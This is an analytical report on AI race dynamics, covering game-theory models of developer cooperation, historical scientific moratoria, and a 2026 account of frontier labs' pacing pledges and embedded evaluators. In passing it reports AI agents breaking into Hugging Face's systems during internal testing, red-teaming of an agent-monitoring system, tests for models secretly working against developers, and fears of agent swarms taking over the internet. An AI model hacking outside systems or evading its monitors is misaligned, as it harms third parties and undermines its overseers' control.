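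Even information about whether a rival has stopped can backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms fears that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With a middling amount, they may stop together at once or race for ever, and either outcome can sustain itself. With a lot of trust, racing for ever becomes unlikely. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon notice and follow, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether the rival stops. In one worked case, speeding up detection first eliminates the outcome in which both stop together, and detection must then become about four times faster before stopping first is worthwhile.

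### When developers meet again

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the others did last time. This repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. One strategy that can do this is what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both developers hold until one of them races, and then both race forever.

At L = 200 and m = 0, a developer that keeps holding gets 46 every round. One that cheats gets 60 in the first round and 20 in every round after that. How these compare depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value now of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is low if a developer is impatient, or if there may not be a next round. Cheating gains 14 at once and then costs 26 in each later round. The later losses are worth 26δ/(1 − δ) today, so cooperation holds if

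14 ≤ 26δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.35.

That is not very demanding. With m = 5 it falls to about 0.23, since moral weight makes cheating less tempting here too.

Slow detection raises the requirement again. If a developer can race for two rounds before its rival notices, δ has to be at least 0.59, and with four rounds at least 0.77. Fudenberg and Koh obtain a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Mutual restraint can't last when the danger from running ahead of safety is low, but is possible however long detection takes when the danger is high. In between, it lasts only if the firms detect cheating quickly enough, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead its rival can't erase. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay in detection.

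All of this depends on future rounds in which developers can punish each other. If they believe that each round has a 70% chance of being the last, δ can't be above 0.3, and the grim trigger fails. If they know which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to hold in that round, so nobody has a reason to hold in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never starts.

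Cooperation is even harder to sustain in a winner-take-all race. If a lone racer won with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the discount factor needed would rise from 0.35 to 0.53. If winning once also settled the matter permanently, the threat to race in the next round would not deter anyone. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very fast progress could make responsible development more like a game played only once. An executive who believes that the next two years will decide everything therefore has less reason to cooperate than one who expects decades of competition, even if both are equally worried about disaster. Asking developers to slow down because AI is advancing very fast may weaken their incentive to cooperate even as it makes them more afraid of disaster.

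An experiment with human players suggests that a developer's position in the race matters as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but they also built up a risk to the player, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players' early choices, their opponent's conduct and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and attitudes to risk alone could not explain the behaviour. The danger fell only on the player who made the unsafe choices, so players had less reason to restrain each other than developers facing a shared disaster would.

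### The numbers nobody knows

The obvious objection is that no one has measured the real payoffs, such as what a disaster would cost a developer or how much a few months' lead is worth. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, since companies that enter a market later often do better.

Two changes that nobody could rule out show how sensitive the results are to such guesses. If L stays at 200 but a lone racer wins with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, racing is worth only 10 extra points. Fear of disaster is then enough to make a developer hold when its rival holds, and no moral weight is required. If the lone racer still wins with probability 0.8 but raises the chance of disaster to only 0.05, m has to be above 24, almost a quarter of the prize.

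The published models have the same problem. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. With a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, the benefit that a racing lab demands before it will slow down is 33 times what a common rule would require. At a 25% risk, it is about 7 times. *Against racing to AGI* advises readers to trust only the order of the payoffs in its tables and ignore the figures. But that order determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and in the two-developer model it changes with the figures.

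Some conclusions are the same for any plausible set of numbers. If racing makes disaster more likely, a developer's fear for itself already gives it some reason not to race, and moral weight has to supply only the rest. Reassuring a developer that its rivals will hold back can't stop it from racing if it would gain by racing while they hold back. Adding companies, each of which might race, can't make it more likely that all of them hold back, unless their presence makes the others more likely to do so.

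Executives don't know L any better than anyone else does, so they act on estimates, which other people can change. People who want the race to continue can do this too, by arguing that the danger is small or that a rival will never stop.

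## When scientists persuaded each other to hold back

Scientists have several times asked each other to stop a line of research because it might do great harm, and people now offer these episodes to AI developers as a model. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could do what geneticists did.

Scientists have some advantages over companies in agreeing to hold back. A new field may have only a few groups able to do the worrying experiment, and most of them know each other. They need the same journals for credit and often the same agencies for money, so an editor or funder can block work when colleagues' appeals fail. The people making the appeal are also often those who would lose most by stopping. A researcher who shelves her own best experiment gives rivals good reason to believe that she takes the danger seriously and isn't trying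 to overtake them. In the two-developer model, this raises p, the estimated chance that a rival will hold.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew how to produce one, and feared from the start that they would lead to bombs. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from participants' papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected this response, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

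By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he learned that uranium atoms could split. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered publishing basic to scientific morality, so Szilard had to overcome a conflicting moral principle as well as self-interest.

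On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a competing group in Paris. He said only that a request for secrecy might follow by cable. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

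Szilard and his friends sent a full plan to Joliot-Curie's group in Paris on 31 March. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that it could work. Joliot-Curie refused, and his final cable, about a week later, read "question studied my opinion is to publish now".

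The French had several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the open exchange of science. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, and he expected privately circulated papers to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were promoting it. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news report had already wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery. Weart suggests they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

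One refusal ended the plan. Columbia published its results too. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and that estimate prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

War then changed the incentives. After September 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while most Americans kept publishing. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards a bomb, without seeing the connection, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already using his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His panel would withhold the sensitive ones, show them to a limited number of researchers and have them published eventually with their original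 dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the censorship was complete. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis".

The government took no part in this. Szilard had raised secrecy with the official uranium committee that April, but the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. Their censorship may have mattered a good deal. At a senior colleague's request, Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement showing that graphite, a common material, would work in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much rarer and which they never had enough of.

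But the Americans had only stopped publishing their fission research, and they continued the work itself. By 1940 secrecy kept that work from Germany, so they had a strategic reason as well as a moral one to withhold it. The same appeal had failed in 1939, when Joliot-Curie thought secrecy would make his group lose its place in the field.

### Dissent inside the bomb project

Physicists also made moral appeals after the United States had begun building the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared Germany would get a bomb first. He left in late 1944, after learning the Germans had abandoned their attempt. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, and the project continued after he left.

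In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The Franck Report warned that the United States would lose the trust it needed to prevent an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The government's scientific advisers, including Fermi and Lawrence, replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard had already taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who refused to share it with President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. He then gathered signatures from project staff for a petition, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

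These appeals came from people with first-hand knowledge, and Rotblat's involved some personal sacrifice. They failed partly because the scientists no longer controlled the decision. In 1940 a few physicists and editors could decide what to publish, but by 1945 the government could use the bomb without their consent.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one such experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that it might be dangerous. In April 1974 Berg convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to consider the risks. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated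 the hazards. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the field's basic techniques.

Many scientists protested the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and as "universally observed". Time's *Doomsday* compared it to the physicists' attempt in 1939. But Berg's group asked for less than Szilard had. It asked biologists to delay the experiments that looked most dangerous, and left them free to do and publish everything else.

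The pause also had a planned end. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and other outsiders present. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that made these precautions a condition of its grants. Restraint therefore depended on persuasion alone for seven months before Asilomar, and for less than two years in all.

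In July 1974, no company was selling anything made with the technique, so little commercial advantage was at stake. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists who held back in 1974 mainly risked being second to a discovery, and that risk was smaller because everyone paused. The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money, so their compliance was voluntary. Asilomar shows that competing researchers can agree to wait, but not whether a company would wait while a rival took its customers.

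### Bird flu, 2012–13

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus more contagious among mammals. An American advisory panel asked the journals to leave out key details. On 20 January 2012 flu researchers, including both group leaders, announced they would stop such work for 60 days. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, noted that such pauses were almost unheard of and that the only other American example was the pause in recombinant DNA research.

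The researchers were defending their work as well as responding to fears about it. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) says they had wanted time to explain the work's public health benefits, describe their safety measures, and let governments review their policies. The reviews took much longer than planned. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that the pause ended on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, when forty of the scientists who had observed it called for work to resume in countries that had dealt with the safety questions.

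Kawaoka now argued that "the greater risk is not doing research", according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. Scientists had stopped the experiments in January 2012 because of the danger they posed, and a year later justified resuming them by pointing to the danger of a natural pandemic. The same argument can be made against any appeal to hold back technology that might save lives.

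The researchers kept their promise for six times as long as planned, which is impressive, but the two leading groups could wait without losing their lead. They had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and both published their results during the pause. Funders also had a lot of power over the researchers. Collins and Fauci, who ran the NIH and its infectious disease institute, publicly praised them for extending the pause. When it ended, laboratories in the United States or with American funding still had to wait for a government decision, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. In October 2014 the government froze new funding for such work and kept it frozen for three years.

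### Editing human embryos

If doctors change the genes of an embryo that will become a child, that child can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to make such changes until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable. They asked for restraint but did not propose a ban, a fixed period or a penalty.

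The first known breach came within three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), a commentary, reports that he cited a 2017 report by the American National Academies as one reason he felt free to proceed. Its author doubts that reading, but thinks that expert bodies had "left the door too open". Even then, the organisers of the summit where he spoke did not explicitly call for a moratorium.

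Other scientists condemned the experiment. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, some of them inventors of the editing technique, asked governments to declare that they would not allow edited embryos to become children for about five years. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) explained that they did not want a permanent ban. That December, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The outrage shows that a norm existed, but the norm had not stopped him. Disapproval came too late because he had kept the work quiet until the girls were born, and the punishment came from a state rather than from other scientists.

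The norm is again under commercial pressure. In May 2025, three societies in the field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call that November in response to what they called commercial efforts to normalise the practice (ISCT, 2025, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*).

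In 2026 a laboratory at Columbia University reported new experiments on editing human embryos. The head of one of the three societies said that the work defied the moratorium. *Human Possibilities*, a newsletter, pointed out that this remark was the only consequence, and argued that a moratorium "binds the people already inclined to be careful". The criticism is fair about enforcement, but the Columbia researchers were not trying to produce a child. A scientist commenting in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* supports such laboratory research but favours a temporary moratorium on heritable use. Shaming a researcher is much harder when scientists disagree about whether the experiment broke a rule.

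### Mirror life, 2024–26

The most recent appeal concerns "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). The accompanying 299-page report asked funders not to pay for the research and asked scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

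Some of the signatories gave up work of their own. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had taken preliminary steps towards a mirror cell before talks with biosecurity experts alarmed her and her colleagues, according to a USA Today story quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. This is one of the clearest cases on record of persuasion by argument, since no accident had occurred and no law was pending. Public money had also been available. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells as recently as 2019.

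By February 2026 the signatories believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Several American funders had said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. A UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had imposed one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert interviewed by Ireland, was disappointed because he thought a rule against research aimed directly at creating mirror life should be uncontroversial. Later in 2026 an American and a Chinese organisation jointly called for national and international safeguards and repeated that such organisms should never exist, according to the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*.

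Scientists agree less about the research that might lead to a mirror organism. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, but some of the tools for producing them would also bring a mirror organism closer. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports that Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who makes such molecules, is among those who consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. In *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026), Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues describe two meetings of Japanese researchers on the subject. At one, most researchers resisted "red lines" when they imagined that their own work might cross them. The majority saw no problem with creating mirror entities that scientists could control, such as fragile artificial cells, as long as laboratories strictly contained them.

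Several of their objections were about evidence. An expert in microbial evolution argued that a mirror organism would adapt slowly outside the laboratory and that the global threat might be fairly low. Participants also warned that regulations are hard to remove. These are reasonable scientific arguments, although they came from people whom a ban would hurt. The scientists who issued the warning invited such counterarguments, which makes their appeal easier to trust but also gives opponents a reason to wait for more data.

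### What made restraint hold

Scientists held back longest when someone else controlled a necessary step in their work. An attempt to keep fission research secret failed in 1939, when every laboratory had to agree, but another succeeded in 1940, when Breit needed only the cooperation of American journal editors. The NIH had similar control over recombinant DNA research through its grants. He Jiankui, by contrast, could start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos without a journal's permission.

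It also helped if researchers could hold back without falling behind their rivals. The flu groups already had their results, and the Berg letter stopped all the relevant laboratories at once. Breit promised authors that their delayed papers would keep their original dates. Szilard's scheme had offered Joliot-Curie much the same protection, but it was little use to someone who doubted that the others would keep to the agreement. So it also mattered who made the appeal. Berg and Adamala were asking others to give up work that they had given up themselves. The French, however, saw Szilard as an outsider, and his leading colleague, Fermi, had never mentioned secrecy to them.

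The main objection to drawing hope from these cases is that in most of them scientists gave up little by holding back. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and making it is probably at least a decade away. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, list a lack of medical need among their reasons for waiting ten years. Participants at the Japanese meeting considered human cloning a rare example of an international ban that had held, and said this might be because cloning offered so little. In the two-developer model, racing gains almost nothing in such cases, so even a small m is enough.

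Voluntary restraint also seldom had to last long on its own. Funding rules followed within two years for recombinant DNA and within three for bird flu, and a criminal court convicted He Jiankui. This weakens the evidence for moral persuasion less than it seems, because the scientists' appeals usually came first and shaped what officials did later. The NIH guidelines built on agreements scientists reached at Asilomar, and in 1940 the government had left secrecy to the physicists. Persuasion also won over the people who controlled funding and publication.

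Frontier developers have fewer such people to win over. They pay for research with money from investors and customers, and they don't need a journal to release a model. Their position is most like Joliot-Curie's in April 1939, when he had rivals he couldn't check and funding that might depend on being first. But he thought the weapon was many years away, whereas the executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 were responding to an appeal that described the danger as close.

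## One developer's appeal to its rivals to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to human existence, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No lab paused, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Musk launched a new lab, xAI, the same year.

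Felstead blames a lack of trust, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei argues instead, in the appeal of September 2026, that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for signs of danger, on this view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the two-developer model, Felstead describes a low p, while Amodei says that holding back would not have made a disaster less likely. Both may be right, though Amodei's company was one of those that didn't pause.

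By June 2026 Anthropic had gone further. According to Felstead, it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with those preferences is in an assurance game. But the offer required nothing of Anthropic until another developer accepted it. Anthropic added that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

### What Amodei asked for

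The September appeal had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
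3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step is meant to let companies verify each other's promises, and Amodei compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Only the second and third steps would slow AI development, and Anthropic could not take them alone.

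ABC News reported that Amodei also ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. Banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would be hardest. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles without ending deterrence.

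Most of the argument is prudential. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce such risks. The moral part is the claim that developers "owe it to humanity to try" and the request that each company act as if OpenAI's worst incident had happened to it. The appeal also asked for less than the 2023 letter did. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and he gave no date, duration or rate.

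### Who agreed, and to what

Three rivals endorsed the appeal that day. Berkowitz reported that Musk wrote simply that "Dario is right" and that Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but said the details needed working through.

None of the three executives had to change his mind. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes their earlier positions. Days before the appeal, OpenAI had promised to push for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Musk had suggested that summer that competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models, because they have an incentive to keep each other honest. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, and in January had said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. The appeal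 therefore probably changed the executives' expectations of each other more than their beliefs about the danger. In an assurance game, that can be enough to produce cooperation, provided each company then acts as the others expect.

They were also agreeing to something vague. Altman said that AI progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. He added that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness.

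Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators, but said a handful of companies must not control the process, which should include other countries and academics. This is a fair point about legitimacy, and also one you would expect from a company outside the leading four. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely but thought Anthropic increased the risk by treating its Claude models too much like people.

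Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination. He argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it causes harm. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips developers use to train their models, said that market forces were already keeping AI development safe and that no new laws were necessary.

In the model, liability raises L by making a developer pay for harm to other people. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so others would still bear most of the harm from the largest disasters. Amodei later replied that companies need both liability and regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Huang's argument is weaker still on this point, because customers judge a product by what it does for them and have little reason to pay for the safety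 of strangers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two chief executives, Amodei and Altman, had committed to embedded evaluators that month, while others, including Musk and Nadella, had signalled general support. Hassabis had endorsed a direction, and Zuckerberg had declined to join. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore the two companies whose executives had made promises specific enough for outsiders to check.

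### Antitrust law and China

An agreement to slow down might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising each other not to build or sell new models.

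The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a pact, a court may condemn it outright. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause believable, but they also help prove that competitors made an illegal agreement.

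Safety may not be a defence. An engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that its ethical ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the risk is a catastrophe caused by AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

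In their September exchange, each executive spoke for his own company. This form carried the least legal risk but also gave each of them the least assurance about what the others would do. Companies can use antitrust law as an excuse for doing nothing, so it counts in Altman's favour that he said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. A statute would remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI.

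No American statute binds Chinese developers, however. David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Amodei had conceded that the American lead limits any slowdown, and he wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports. He still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the same limit. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment research will take.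 If a year or two is enough for substantial progress, as Amodei hopes, restraint by American companies could achieve a lot. If it takes much longer, those companies could all sincerely try to slow down and still not slow down enough.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI before the appeal. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits as short and narrow. Amodei went further, promising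 continuing access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic began to follow through within a week. On 18 September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic would be paying its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

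Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it kept the right to redact non-public information.

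Anthropic used that right heavily. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

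This is a respectable reason, because publishing the best ways to speed up AI research would help rivals go faster, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without seeing what Anthropic removed. METR was at least allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to trust without being able to check.

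METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's findings on the acceleration of research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The access therefore had a real downside for Anthropic, and it is hard to see why a company interested only in publicity would have accepted that.

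### Evaluators at OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI too. Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and the principles they should follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

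The four agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

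Apollo and Transluce described their terms in enough detail to set beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing, by Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
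| What the company may keep out of reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may reveal about limits | Whether redactions occurred and affected important findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

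*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish what it finds. This gap is serious because the models that hacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing.

Apollo's contact with OpenAI's staff is also restricted. NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. The employee therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo privately. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able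 to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied, correctly, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, as Anthropic had also said. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some of the terms are also good. Transluce is taking no payment, and its full, unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's board-level safety committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limitations publicly as an essential part of the deal. Transluce also intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

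Still, the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees who do similar work. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of this. Mowshowitz welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to act, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a pledge to the government, and did not mention Altman's promise. So OpenAI did change its conduct after the appeal, but by less than its chief executive had announced.

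### Anthropic slows down a little

Anthropic first announced a deliberate slowdown in the essay of 30 November. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

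Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, the wait delays the full automation of AI research in the model by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

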